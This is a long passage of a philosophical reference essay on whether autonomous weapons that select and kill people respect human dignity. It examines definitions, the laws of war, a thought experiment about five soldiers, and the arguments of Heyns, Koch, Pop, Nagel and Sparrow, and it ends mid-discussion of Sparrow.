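# Whether delegating life-or-death targeting decisions to AI respects human dignity

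## What the question is and how it is put

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. The best-known example in Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the United States Navy in 1980. It detects and tracks incoming missiles, fires at them and checks whether it has hit them, without input from its operator during the engagement.

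The Phalanx shoots at objects, but the moral dispute begins when the target is a person. Some philosophers, lawyers and campaigners hold that a machine should never decide to kill a human being, however accurate it is, because such a death violates human dignity, the worth that every person has simply as a person, which others must respect and nobody can lose. Others reply that a lawful killing by a machine is no worse than one by a human, or that using a well-built weapon might show people more respect than sending a frightened soldier. Diplomats are also discussing these weapons, and in November 2026 they agreed to two more years of talks without committing to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

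### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition above follows the United States Department of Defense's. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view because the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch and many scholars use similar definitions. Having an off switch does not change whether a weapon counts as autonomous. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector. A commander can shut it down, but the gun still selects and engages targets on its own, faster than any supervisor could react.

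On the usual assumption, as Sari explains, these weapons "select" targets by comparing what their sensors pick up with a target profile supplied by an operator. The profile is the set of sensed features (shape, heat, movement, signal) that triggers an attack when something matches it. A person has therefore chosen the kind of thing to attack, and the weapon finds the instances. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a working draft by the United Nations expert group on these weapons, makes clear that a system stays in the category even though a person set the parameters.

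"Autonomous" also means less here than it does in moral philosophy. Lundgren and Wood insist that machines execute processes and do not make choices in any sense that matters to ethics or law. On that view, saying that a machine "decides" to kill is shorthand for saying that no human picked out this particular victim. Whether somebody has still decided, and who, is one of the points in dispute.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, even if its pilot is a continent away, because the pilot still watches a video feed, chooses the target and releases the weapon. Steering itself to a target that somebody has already chosen does not make a missile autonomous either.

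Landmines are a harder case. Lundgren and Wood point out that the standard definition covers them, since a mine, once laid, detonates without further human action. The differences are of degree. A mine stays still and responds to pressure, whether from a soldier's foot or a child's, while the weapons now in dispute search an area and compare several features before they strike. These differences are enough to tell the two apart in practice, but anyone who objects that no human being chose the victim still has to address mines.

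Decision-support systems differ more sharply because they apply no force themselves. They propose or rank targets, and a human formally approves the attack. According to press reports summarised by Sari, Israel's Habsora system cross-checks telephone, imagery and location data to suggest targets to analysts. The extent of human judgment varies, and Sari notes that automation can reduce the operator's role to confirming the software's suggestions.

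### Whom the laws of war allow soldiers to kill

International humanitarian law, the rules that govern fighting during a war, protects civilians mainly through two principles. Distinction allows attackers to target combatants and military objects but never civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Before weighing harm against advantage, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful.

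The roboticist Noel Sharkey split proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is working out which munition, fired near a school, would kill the fewest children, and software might well be able to do that. The hard problem is judging whether the military gain justifies firing anything near the school at all, which he thought required an accountable human commander.

Neither principle protects an enemy soldier. Perišić (2025), in *Killed by Robot or Human*, states that the law permits killing combatants regardless of what they are doing, so a soldier asleep in a barracks is as lawful a target as one at a machine gun. Moral philosophers express the idea behind this rule by saying that combatants are liable to attack, meaning that by taking part in the fighting they have lost the usual protection against being killed. A common rationale is that soldiers on each side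 threaten the other and have the same permission to kill in return.

The licence has limits. Soldiers regain their protection when they surrender or when wounds or sickness put them out of the fight. Commanders may not order that there be no survivors. The law also forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, even against soldiers who may lawfully be killed. So a person can be liable to attack and still have a claim to be spared certain ways of dying. Those who raise the dignity objection argue that being killed on an AI's decision should count as another of these.

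Outside armed conflict, only human rights law applies to policing, and it ties lethal force to a person's conduct. An officer may kill only in exceptional circumstances, such as defending someone against unlawful violence, and never because of the group a person belongs to. A profile of how someone looks or moves gives very little evidence of whether killing them is the last resort. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore concludes that police use of autonomous weapons against people would likely be incompatible with human rights law. The objection is harder to make in war, where the law already allows killing people because of the category they belong to.

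### Objections a better machine would answer

Much of the case against autonomous weapons does not concern dignity. Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, separates arguments about what the weapons can do from arguments about whether anyone should use them even if they were capable. Noel Sharkey's objections about distinction belong to the first group. Sensors do not reliably tell a fighter from a civilian or from a wounded man. Nobody has written a definition of "civilian" that a computer could apply. Machines also lack the understanding of a situation that lets a person see that insurgents are burying their dead, or that children carrying rifles were forced to do so.

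These objections are contingent because they depend on the technology's present faults and would no longer apply if engineers fixed them. They can still be strong and lasting. Amanda Sharkey doubts that machines will ever acquire the understanding they would need, and she considers this the most convincing ground for a ban. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

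An in-principle objection would still apply if the weapon worked perfectly and obeyed the laws of war. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations rapporteur on unlawful killings, did most to bring this kind of objection into the debate. He argued that even a weapon that obeyed the law as well as human soldiers or better should not kill without meaningful human control, a disputed standard for how much human judgement must govern a weapon's use of force.

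Only in-principle objections to autonomous weapons raise the dignity question. Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes a farmer for a fighter and kills him. The killing is wrong because he was a civilian, and it would have been just as wrong if a human gunner had made the same mistake. Dignity adds a separate objection only where the weapon lawfully kills the right person and the killing is still said to be wrong.

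The objections do not always sort neatly. Heyns also argued that the weapons would sometimes err and that nobody would then be accountable. That argument applies only if the weapons make errors, but his further claim, that a killing without human deliberation is arbitrary, applies even to a perfect weapon. Another objection is that leaders will go to war more readily when none of their own soldiers are at risk. A flawless weapon would, if anything, increase that risk, but this objection concerns the number of wars and leaves open whether the person killed has suffered a special wrong.

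### What dignity means, and whose it is

People use the word "dignity" in ways that seem to contradict each other. We say that concentration camps robbed prisoners of their dignity, and also that the prisoners had a dignity no guard could take away. Amanda Sharkey, drawing on the philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt, resolves the apparent contradiction by distinguishing different senses of the word.

Dignity as inherent worth belongs to everyone equally and permanently. The preamble to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights invokes this idea, and Perišić traces its core to Immanuel Kant, for whom a person has an unconditional worth beyond comparison with anything else. Dignity as status is an older notion of rank. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that modern societies have raised everyone to a high rank, so that every human being can now expect some of the respect once reserved for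 nobles. Dignified treatment concerns how people deal with one another. It comes in degrees, and contempt, humiliation or exclusion can damage it.

The objection depends on which sense of dignity is meant. If dignity means inherent worth, no missile can destroy it. A killing can violate it only by failing to respect it, and the objector must explain what that failure consists in. If dignity means status, one might say that being killed by a lesser thing insults a person's rank, though the lawyer Ariadna Pop, whose discussion Amanda Sharkey reports, observes that opponents of these weapons do not argue this way. The objection is hardest to support when dignity means dignified treatment and death is instant. Someone who never learns what killed him cannot feel humiliated by it, so the objector would have to claim that a person can be degraded without noticing. That is plausible for some wrongs,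 such as mocking a corpse, but it needs an argument here.

Writers also disagree about whose dignity is at stake. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher considers civilians the only serious candidates. Soldiers, he says, know what war involves and can often opt out, whereas civilians live under the threat and usually cannot leave. Perišić answers that if dignity is the intrinsic value of every human being, soldiers have it too. Her reply seems right, since many conscripts cannot opt out, and joining an army makes a person liable to attack without making him worth less. It follows only that autonomous weapons might fail to respect soldiers, not that they do.

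Heyns argued that an autonomous weapon also affects the dignity of those who use it and those in whose name it kills, because they give up the chance to act as moral persons in a matter of life and death. This objection differs from one based on the target's dignity, which gives the target a claim against the attacker. The delegators' own dignity gives them a duty about how they kill, which they could breach even if the target had no complaint.

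### Five soldiers, three versions

Suppose five uniformed soldiers carrying rifles are crossing open ground in wartime. None is wounded or trying to surrender, and no civilians are nearby. In each of three versions of the story, the same missile kills all five at once.

In the hand-picked version, an enemy soldier watches the five on a screen, recognises them as hostile troops and fires.

In the approved-list version, software sifts the sensor feeds and draws up a target list that includes the five. An officer reads and approves the list, and the missile is launched.

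In the target-profile version, a commander marks out an area, sets a profile that fits uniformed people carrying rifles, and launches the missile. It searches the area, finds the five and strikes them, though the commander never knew they existed.

The three versions resemble uses that the United States listed for separate study in *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the UN expert group: carrying out an operator's intention to strike a specific target, informing a human decision, and attacking targets that the operator had not specifically intended to strike. In a companion statement, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), the United States asked whether people worry about a type of weapon or about the way somebody uses it. To separate these worries, the versions keep the missile the same and vary only its use. The expert group characterises autonomous weapons by what they can do, so a missile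 that can search for its own targets may count as one even when a soldier aims it by hand.

The difference between the hand-picked and target-profile versions can be small. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair distinguished a set of targets chosen by the planners, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses what to attack. If the commander had spotted this squad and launched the missile at it, leaving the details to the missile, the case would have been a hand-picked one.

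The test case stipulates that no law is broken and that the deaths are physically identical. A lawyer might dispute the first stipulation for the target-profile version. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target attaches to the actual person or object under attack, so a commander cannot fully discharge it at launch, before anyone knows who will be there. The ICRC goes further and wants a new prohibition on any autonomous weapon whose target profile represents people. These are serious points about what the law requires or should require. But a new prohibition needs a reason, and the test case is meant to show whether dignity can be that reason. It therefore assumes that the weapon is lawful and accurate, to see what objection remains.

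The remaining difference is how a human choice led to five deaths. Someone picked out these men, approved software's selection of them, or adopted a rule that turned out to fit them. If the target-profile version wrongs the five men, or degrades the commander, in a way that the hand-picked version does not, this difference must explain why. The approved-list version is difficult for both sides because a person did approve the targets, but it is unclear how much thought that approval must involve before it matters.

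Five answers have serious defenders. The first is that the target-profile version treats the men as mere objects that match a pattern, however accurately. The second is that enemies owe each other a kind of respect even while they kill, and withhold it when they leave the killing to a machine. The third is that only a moral agent, a being that can understand moral reasons, act on them and bear responsibility, may decide to kill, and no commander may hand that decision to anything else. The fourth, held by sceptics, is that dignity does not single out the target-profile version, because whatever seems to offend against dignity there also occurs in much ordinary warfare. The fifth is that respect depends on how the weapon behaves, so a missile that reliably held its fire when one of the five raised his hands would treat them better than a soldier who did not.

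## The view that machine killing treats a person as an object

In the target-profile version of the story, the commander knew that his missile would kill anyone in the area who fitted the profile, but he knew nothing about the five men who did. According to the first version of the dignity objection, this is how people treat objects. A farmer who sprays a field does not consider each insect, and has no reason to. On this view, the commander failed to respect the men as persons because he killed them in the same way, even though the law allowed him to kill them.

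### The argument in steps

Defenders of the objection rarely set it out in full. In its plainest form it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human dignity forbids treating any person as a mere thing, including an enemy soldier whom it is lawful to kill.
2. Killing a person without anyone considering him as a person treats him as a mere thing.
3. A weapon that attacks whatever matches its target profile kills people without anyone considering them.
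4. Therefore, killing people with such a weapon violates their dignity.

According to Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, most writers on the subject go on to infer that using these weapons without meaningful human control is morally prohibited, and that it should therefore be illegal. These are separate steps, and someone could accept the conclusion above while doubting both.

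Few people who believe in human dignity will reject the first premise. The argument then succeeds only if some sense of "considering" makes both the second and third premises true. If the word means thinking about whether this particular man should die, the third premise is clearly true, since nobody thought about the five soldiers. But the second is then hard to believe, because riflemen in a firefight seldom think about anyone in that way, and we do not usually say that they treat the enemy as things. If "considering" means only being aware that one is killing human beings, the second premise is plausible but the third is doubtful, since a commander who sets a profile for people carrying rifles knows that people will die.

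### "Death by algorithm"

Christof Heyns put this objection to governments in his 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council, and applied it to enemy fighters as well as civilians. He mentioned critics who thought autonomous weapons would treat people like vermin, and he himself compared the weapons to a mechanised pesticide. In *Autonomous weapons systems*, Heyns (2016) wrote that armed drones had already removed the killer's body from the battlefield, and that autonomous weapons would remove his mind as well, because he would no longer decide when to use force or against whom.

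Heyns (2017) gave the fullest statement of this view in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, calling such a killing "death by algorithm". He separates two questions, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?". To answer the first, he imagines experts comparing the results of human and machine targeting and trying to tell them apart. The machines would pass if they consistently did at least as well as humans, even if they still made some mistakes. The second is a question of principle, and it also covers people the first leaves out, those whom the law allows soldiers to kill.

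Heyns takes from the philosopher Peter Asaro the claim that nobody may hand over the decision to kill. He also argues that a man who has lost his legal protection against attack keeps his other rights, including dignity, which entitles him to be taken seriously as a separate and irreplaceable individual. Heyns mentions two ways of treating somebody as an object. Slave-owners value slaves only as instruments, while people who carry out massacres often give their victims no value at all. The target of an autonomous weapon seems closer to the massacre victim. Heyns describes him as an object that has to be destroyed, and his death as indistinguishable from that of anyone else who happened to be in range.

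Heyns supports this with a comparison to the mandatory death penalty. Many lawyers who tolerate capital punishment still think it wrong for a legislature to decide in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, because a judge has to look at the particular case. Somebody who programs or activates an autonomous weapon also decides in advance, based on an imagined situation, that whoever meets the criteria will be killed. The comparison identifies a real feature of these weapons. But a death sentence is supposed to depend on what the prisoner has done and deserves, whereas soldiers are liable to attack regardless of what they individually deserve. The laws of war already permit killing by category, which is what the mandatory death penalty is criticised for, so the comparison counts against ordinary warfare as much as against the new weapons.

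One could also argue that an algorithm is less arbitrary than a person, because it applies the same standard to everyone and is not affected by mood or fatigue. Heyns replies that no two battles are exactly alike, so a consistent standard may be too blunt, and that genocide is also consistent. The first objection would no longer apply if the weapon were good enough. The second would still hold, though it shows only that consistent treatment is not necessarily good treatment.

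Heyns accepts that if machines came to surpass human soldiers, a prohibition might lead to very large numbers of deaths. He replies that human rights do not always favour the safest option. We forbid torture even where it might save people, and we limit surveillance even where it might expose a plot. This shows that a wrong can be serious enough to outweigh lives saved. But the example of torture does not establish whether killing on a profile match is a wrong of that kind, which is the point in dispute.

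Heyns also makes a concession that fits awkwardly with the rest of his paper. He says that people are not reduced to objects where humans keep meaningful control over the weapon, and he can foresee control being meaningful even if humans only write the original program and have a real opportunity to override it. Suppose the missile in the target-profile version gave its commander thirty seconds to call off each strike, but he was looking at another screen. The five men might then die under human control by Heyns's test, even though nobody would have considered them any more than if there had been no chance to override.

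### Kant and the mousetrap

Philosophers who make this objection usually draw on Immanuel Kant. His formula of humanity, as quoted in *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023), requires us to treat humanity "never merely as a means, but also always as an end". The part about means doesn't fit killing in battle well. A kidnapper uses his hostage because he needs her to get a ransom. A soldier who shoots an enemy doesn't need the enemy for anything and would have preferred him not to be there. He is removing an obstacle, which may be wrong but is not using someone. Dieter Birnbacher, in a list of basic rights that Sharkey reports, explains being treated merely as a means as being exposed to severe harm, or the risk of it, without consent. On that account, nearly everyone who dies in battle is treated merely as a means, whether or not a machine killed them.

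So the Kantian has to rely on the demand that we always treat people as ends. This demand applies whether or not anyone is being used, and it naturally covers the charge that nobody considered the five soldiers. But it is much less clear what it requires of someone who is entitled to kill.

In 2013, Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn compared an autonomous weapon to a mousetrap. They argued that a trap is acceptable for killing a mouse but that we owe a human being more, and that a robot is only a more sophisticated trap, without a soldier's concern for dignity or honour. They accept that machines sometimes kill people by accident, but argue that to program a machine to kill people is to "treat a rational being as if it were merely an object" (quoted in Pop 2018, *Autonomous weapons systems: a threat to human dignity?*).

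The mousetrap comparison is effective, but it doesn't separate the trap's inability to know what it has caught from the householder's view of mice as pests. The householder's view seems to matter more, since he would show the mouse no greater respect by killing it with a broom. If the same is true of weapons, the wrong lies in how the commander regards the enemy, and a commander need not regard enemy soldiers as pests. He might have defined the target profile narrowly, kept the search area small and hated having to do any of it. Johnson and Axinn could answer that the method itself expresses contempt, whatever its user feels, as spitting on someone does. That is possible, but spitting is an insult because people understand it as one, and it is not obvious that a soldier would find a missile that selected him more insulting than one that a person aimed at him.

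In *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons*, the lawyer Ozlem Ulgen (2016) takes two ideas of dignity from Kant, as a status that carries rights and duties and as respectful treatment. On the first, she argues that autonomous weapons deny the equality of persons, because their users escape physical danger while the people they attack face more of it, and that the weapons weaken the duty not to harm others. On the second, she argues that replacing human combatants with machines debases life by treating people as disposable, inanimate objects rather than as thinking beings with value in themselves. According to Sharkey, Ulgen also points to the humiliation and suffering that the weapons may cause, such as the burning of bodies by certain Hellfire missiles, and to the strain on civilians who live under the threat.

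Several of these charges are serious, but they also apply to weapons that humans control. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone is just as safe, and a Hellfire missile burns people in the same way if a human fires it. Only the claim about disposable objects is specific to the target-profile version, and to support it Ulgen needs the second premise as much as Johnson and Axinn do.

### Rights, ubuntu and the image of God

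Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) reaches this conclusion from human rights law rather than from Kant. It argues that fully autonomous weapons threaten the rights to life and to a remedy, and undermine the principle of dignity underlying those rights. Bonnie Docherty, who wrote the report, reasoned that an inanimate machine could neither respect the value of a life nor grasp what its loss means, so letting it decide to kill would degrade the person killed. This argument is attractive because governments have already accepted human rights treaties and need not first be persuaded of a philosophy.

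Human rights treaties differ in how they treat dignity. Heyns observes that the main United Nations covenant on civil and political rights mentions dignity only in passing, and that the European Convention does not recognise a right to it. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights explicitly recognises this right. The African Commission, which oversees the Charter, reads the right to life as a right to a dignified life, and has stated that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control. Heyns therefore presents his case as an African one. He argues that if the law protects dignified life and not just biological survival, we cannot decide whether a weapon may be used only by counting the lives it saves.

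The lawyer Thompson Chengeta, whom Heyns cites, connects dignity to ubuntu, an idea from the Nguni languages of southern Africa that Heyns explains as "I am because we are". The Commission similarly describes the value of one person's life as tied to the value of the lives of others. Kant, by contrast, bases dignity on each person's capacity to recognise moral principles and act on them. If a person's standing instead depends partly on how others relate to him, then a killing in which no human being relates to the victim at all might damage that standing directly. It might also damage the community that killed him. But war has already broken most of the relations between enemies, so anyone who argues from ubuntu has to explain which relations remain for the machine to damage. Heyns also worries that rich countries may send robots against people in poor ones, but this objection concerns unequal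 power and would apply to piloted drones too.

Religious writers ground dignity in the belief that God made human beings in his own image. *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on artificial intelligence, takes this view and holds that nobody's worth depends on abilities or achievements. It also endorses Pope Francis's demand that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, Pope Leo XIV complained that political and military leaders were evading responsibility by delegating life-and-death decisions to machines. Both texts emphasise the missing human judgement more than the idea that the victim becomes an object. The appeal to God's image strongly supports the first premise because it extends dignity to all enemies, but it does not explain why killing by a machine offends against that image more than killing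 by a rifleman.

The appeal is also limited because, as the Catholic theologian Bernhard Koch points out in *Human Dignity and "Autonomous" Robotics* (2024), it presupposes both God and creation, and many people who believe in human dignity believe in neither. Diplomats may find it useful that these traditions can agree on the first premise for different reasons, since the parties to a treaty don't have to share a theology. But the second premise is the one that needs support, and of these grounds only ubuntu provides much.

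### People as data points

Campaigners have more recently called this wrong "digital dehumanisation". Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), by Catherine Connolly, defines it as a process that reduces humans to data and then uses the data for decisions or actions that harm them. Connolly places autonomous weapons at the extreme end of a range. Algorithms that give students the wrong grades or refuse someone a mortgage are towards the mild end. Others wrongly flag people for welfare fraud or lead to their arrest through a mistaken face match. She argues that an autonomous weapon works in a similar way because it matches sensor readings to a target profile and never "sees" a human being.

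That describes the mechanism accurately and makes the complaint easy to grasp for people who have never thought about war but have disputed an automated decision by a bank. Connolly concedes, however, that turning information about people into data is not always a problem. A heart monitor does this to every patient in intensive care, so it cannot be wrong in itself. Most of her examples trouble us because the results were mistaken or unfair. The case of the five soldiers involves no mistakes, so it is less clear how much of the comparison still applies. Her questions about who builds the profiles, and from what data, are good ones, but building better profiles could address some of them.

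The other versions of the story also involve data. In the approved-list version, software reduces the five men to entries before an officer sees them. In the hand-picked version, the soldier watches shapes on a screen. Koch warns the campaigners that if they argue that machine killing violates dignity because it turns people into data points, governments will reply that existing military systems do this too. To be consistent, the campaigners would have to condemn those systems as well, and states that believe they have used them successfully are unlikely to agree.

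The claim is more convincing if the wrong is that nobody considers the person beyond the data. A nurse who reads a monitor can also look at the patient, but nobody looks at the man who matches a target profile. However, this restates the third premise in newer language, and it still leaves open what kind of attention a person is owed.

### The hijacked aircraft

Heyns finds legal support in a German case. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law allowing the defence minister to order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner. In February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck it down, partly on grounds of human dignity. German lawyers apply the "object formula", which *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) explains as a ban on treating individuals as mere objects for achieving other people's goals.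 Heyns thinks the law was wrong partly because the legislature decided in advance, about a hypothetical case, that a certain category of people could be killed. He sees the same fault in programming an autonomous weapon.

Heyns writes of the dignity of "those on board", but the Court did not treat everyone on board alike. Its objection concerned the passengers and crew. They had taken no part in the crime and could not escape, and the state would have killed them to save people on the ground. That made them mere objects of a rescue operation. About the hijackers the Court concluded the opposite. If only attackers were on the plane, shooting it down would not offend against their dignity. The state treats an attacker as a responsible subject when it holds him to the consequences of his own free actions, and he can avert those consequences by giving up the attack. (The law fell for those cases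 too, but only because the constitution did not allow the federal government to use the armed forces in this way.)

This greatly weakens the judgment as support for a claim that combatants' dignity is violated. The five soldiers are armed members of a hostile force and are more like the hijackers than the passengers. The judgment also counts against Heyns's reading, because the same law authorised the killing of hijackers in advance and as a category, and the Court found no violation of their dignity in that. The Court rejected the law as it applied to the passengers because they were innocent and because of the use the state would have made of their deaths. Civilians whom an attack on soldiers is expected to kill are more like the passengers, although the Court was dealing with a peacetime emergency and not with the law of armed conflict.

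Part of the argument can still be defended for soldiers. The Court respected the hijacker as a subject by tying his death to what he had chosen to do. A targeting profile for uniformed people with rifles does not depend on such choices. It fits volunteers and conscripts equally, and it may fit a man who has already decided to desert that night. The argument faces a difficulty, however, because the laws of war do not depend on such choices either.

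### If every weapon ends a person's choices

Pop, who trained as a philosopher and works as a Swiss diplomat, doubts that appeals to Kant support the conclusion. She takes dignity to be a value that comes from autonomy, our ability to make our own choices. Killing a man against his will destroys that ability whether he is killed by an autonomous weapon, a rifle, an air strike or a remotely controlled missile. She could find nothing that made autonomous weapons especially objectionable, and no explanation in the literature of what would. She thinks the appeal to rank is no stronger, because it would imply that viruses and wild animals violate the dignity of the people they kill. She recommends leaving the word "dignity" out of the debate until those who use it say what they mean.

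Her criticism shows that an opponent of these weapons cannot argue from people's infinite worth alone, because the same reasoning would forbid killing them by hand. It is less effective against the argument set out above, in which the violation is that nobody considered the man, not that he lost the power to choose. She also tests Kant using the wrong notion of autonomy. She correctly explains that he meant the capacity to govern oneself by moral principles, not merely the freedom to make one's own choices, but then uses the latter in her test.

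Defenders of the objection ought to accept what her virus example suggests. A person who releases a virus does wrong, but the virus itself wrongs nobody because it has no obligations. Likewise, a missile cannot wrong anyone by failing to respect them, because it was never expected to. If there is a violation, the people who built, approved or launched the weapon committed it, so the objection has to be about what they did.

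### Soldiers also fire at uniforms

The case in which a soldier picks the targets by hand raises a harder problem for this view. The soldier at the screen does not know the five men's names or whether they wanted to fight. He responds to the pattern of an enemy uniform, and the law requires no more. If killing a man because he fits a pattern treats him as an object, then soldiers have treated each other as objects since they began wearing uniforms.

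Heyns accepts that commanders may target people by status, but he argues that force in war has always had to be both legal and judged necessary and warranted by a human being in the particular case. An autonomous weapon removes the second requirement. A soldier who sees an enemy uniform knows that he may fire, but he still has to decide whether he will. The weapon needs only a match with its target profile, so nothing else about the person can make a difference, including things that might have moved a human being to spare them.

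This difference between the versions gives the second premise a more definite meaning. We treat someone as a mere instance of a type when we decide what happens to him solely by the features of that type, whatever else may be true of him. We treat nails and weeds this way. The argument would be that a person is always more than the features that make it lawful to kill him, and that whoever kills him must at least be able to notice this.

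But the commander who launched the missile also passed a second threshold. He judged it necessary to attack the troops in that area, and he could have decided otherwise. He made that judgement earlier, about whoever might be there, not about these five. Heyns must therefore insist on a judgement about the particular people, which many soldiers never make. A gunner who fires at muzzle flashes in the dark has no time to make one, and his orders often don't allow it. If he treats the enemy as objects, the wrong is common in war and autonomous weapons only add to it. If he doesn't, because he could have held back, then whether the man he killed was treated as an object must depend on a capacity that played no part in the killing.

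It seems better for the objector to accept that the gunner falls short, but to distinguish a lapse from a deliberate plan. Fear and darkness may excuse someone who fires without thinking, but they do not excuse a commander who sets up the killing so that nobody can think about the people killed. Ordinary soldiers' failings therefore do not justify the commander's plan, though this argument does not show that the plan is wrong.

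### Knowing that one is killing a human being

Koch gives the most careful defence of this kind, and he begins by rejecting weaker ones. If an ugly death offends dignity, he argues, precise autonomous weapons might be an improvement, because crude weapons have left many soldiers to die slowly and without care. He also argues that it can't be degrading in general for a machine to act on a human body, since most of us would choose a robot to remove our appendix if it were safer than a surgeon.

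Koch argues that killing differs from surgery because it is final and does not serve the person it is done to. It therefore requires a minimum of recognition: the killer should at least be aware that he is killing a human being, meaning someone who is conscious and has a relation to the world, as he does himself. A weapon without consciousness cannot have this awareness. For the machine, Koch says, killing a person is no different from moving a pile of stones or potatoes. People who use such a weapon bypass the recognition they owe, and this can itself violate dignity.

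The point about uniforms doesn't defeat Koch's reply, because he asks for so little. The soldier at the screen knows that the five are men, even if he knows nothing else about them. His reply also explains how someone can violate a dignity that nobody can lose. The five keep their worth, and the wrong is to arrange their deaths so that nothing in the process acknowledges it.

Koch's argument is weakest on the commander, who set a target profile for people and so knew that he would be killing people. If that general awareness is enough, the commander met Koch's minimum before the missile launched, and the missile's own unawareness matters no more than a bullet's. To avoid this result, Koch has to require awareness of the particular people killed, at or near the time they die. This requirement has some merit, because a commander could know that such missiles will kill people and launch them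 for years without ever facing the fact that anyone in particular has died. But it also applies well beyond autonomous weapons, for example to shells fired at a map square.

In the approved-list version, the officer met the requirement if he understood the entries as people and could have struck one off. If he approved two hundred entries in a minute, he probably did not meet it, even though he signed the list.

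Koch calls the ground for this argument shaky. He says that it rests on a moral intuition and doubts that everyone would find it plausible enough to support an international campaign. He advises campaigners to emphasize the security risks instead. His assessment seems fair for war, where the law already allows killing by category. It may understate the argument's strength in policing, where the law ties lethal force to a person's own conduct and so gives that person a claim to be considered individually. A weapon that fired on a profile match would deny that claim, and this objection follows from existing law without requiring a new moral intuition.

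## The view that it breaks the respect enemies owe each other

Koch requires only that the killer be aware of killing a human being. Other philosophers think that soldiers who are trying to kill each other still have a moral relationship, which limits how they may go about it, and that a commander who leaves the killing to an autonomous weapon abandons that relationship. On this view, the commander could have wronged the five soldiers even if he never thought of them as things, because he failed to treat them as one enemy should treat another.

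### Nagel on fighting clean

The idea goes back to *War and Massacre* (1972), which the American philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote during the Vietnam War. He wanted to explain why some acts of war are wrong even when they would save more lives than they take. Utilitarians care about what will happen, while the people Nagel calls absolutists also care about what they are doing to someone, and think no good result can justify certain acts. Unlike pacifists, they allow some killing, so they need a principle that separates a fair attack from an atrocity.

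Nagel admits that the principle is hard to state. Roughly, whatever we intentionally do to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject". It should express an attitude to him and not just to the situation, and he should be able to recognise himself as its object. Hostility is therefore a personal relation, and we must direct it at the people who provoke it and at whatever about them provokes it.

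If a man is throwing grenades at you and you fire a machine gun at him, Nagel thinks you are treating him as a human being, because you are responding directly to the threat he poses. But if you shot his wife and children nearby to distract and capture him, you would be treating them as mere means. You would also be failing to respect him, because you would be getting at him through people who have nothing to do with the fight. Nagel considered Hiroshima the same crime on a larger scale. He suggests asking what an attacker could say to the victim. A soldier with a bayonet can say "It's either you or me", but a torturer has nothing comparable to say to his prisoner.

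The principle also restricts what soldiers may do to each other. Nagel condemns dum-dum bullets and flamethrowers because they do far more damage than it takes to stop a soldier, and so attack the man as well as the combatant. But in one footnote he says he is not at all sure why we may try to kill people who are trying to kill us, rather than merely try to stop them. In another he wonders whether modern war has become too impersonal to count as an acceptable form of hostility, in which case his principle would in practice require pacifism.

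The target-profile version does fairly well by this standard. The profile picks out the five men by their uniforms and rifles, which are closely connected to the threat they pose. The commander could truthfully say to any of them, "You are carrying arms for an army that is fighting mine." They have no chance to recognise that the attack is aimed at them, but they would have none if the soldier at the screen fired a missile either. If the target-profile version still breaks Nagel's principle, it must be because nobody had any attitude to these particular men.

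### Sparrow's claim that nobody decides

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made that argument in *Robots and respect* (2016). He first concedes that in restricted settings, such as anti-submarine warfare or combat between aircraft, autonomous weapons might distinguish military from civilian objects reliably, perhaps better than people do. He therefore needs an objection that applies even to weapons that make this distinction reliably.

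Sparrow takes from Nagel the idea that the rules protecting people in war rest on respect for the humanity of everyone involved. On this view, following the rules takes more than sorting people correctly into fighters and civilians. A soldier who asks whether the person in front of him might be a civilian accepts that this person may have a right not to be attacked, and so acknowledges his humanity. Only a moral agent can do this. A machine can sort people, but it doesn't understand what it is sorting. When it selects a target, Sparrow says, there is "no one who decides whether the target of the attack should live or ...", and the relationship that makes killing compatible with respect is missing.

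This would explain why the objection applies even to an accurate system. A widow who receives a letter of condolence composed and posted by a program has not heard from anyone, even if every word is right.

### If the robot is only a tool

Sparrow himself raises the main difficulty with his argument, which treats the robot as the killer. We could equally see the robot as the means by which a commander kills, in which case the relationship that matters is between the commander and the people who die. The commander does not know who they are, but an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away seldom knows that either. Nobody can know who a mine's victim will be until somebody treads on it. If people who use these weapons can respect their enemies, so can a commander who uses an autonomous weapon.

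Many people are already uneasy about mines and anonymous long-range killing, and Sparrow points out that comparing these methods with autonomous weapons could instead increase that unease. But the ethics of war has not ruled out every weapon that kills unknown people at no risk to its user, and he thinks it might be unfair to reject autonomous weapons for that reason alone.

Sparrow could escape the difficulty if the weapon were more than a tool. He counts a weapon as autonomous only if some uncertainty remains, even when it works perfectly, about what it will attack and why. Such a weapon might have enough agency, or a close enough imitation of it, to break the link between the commander's intention and the deaths. Sparrow accepts that this is controversial, and that at least some of the weapons then under development would probably have no agency.

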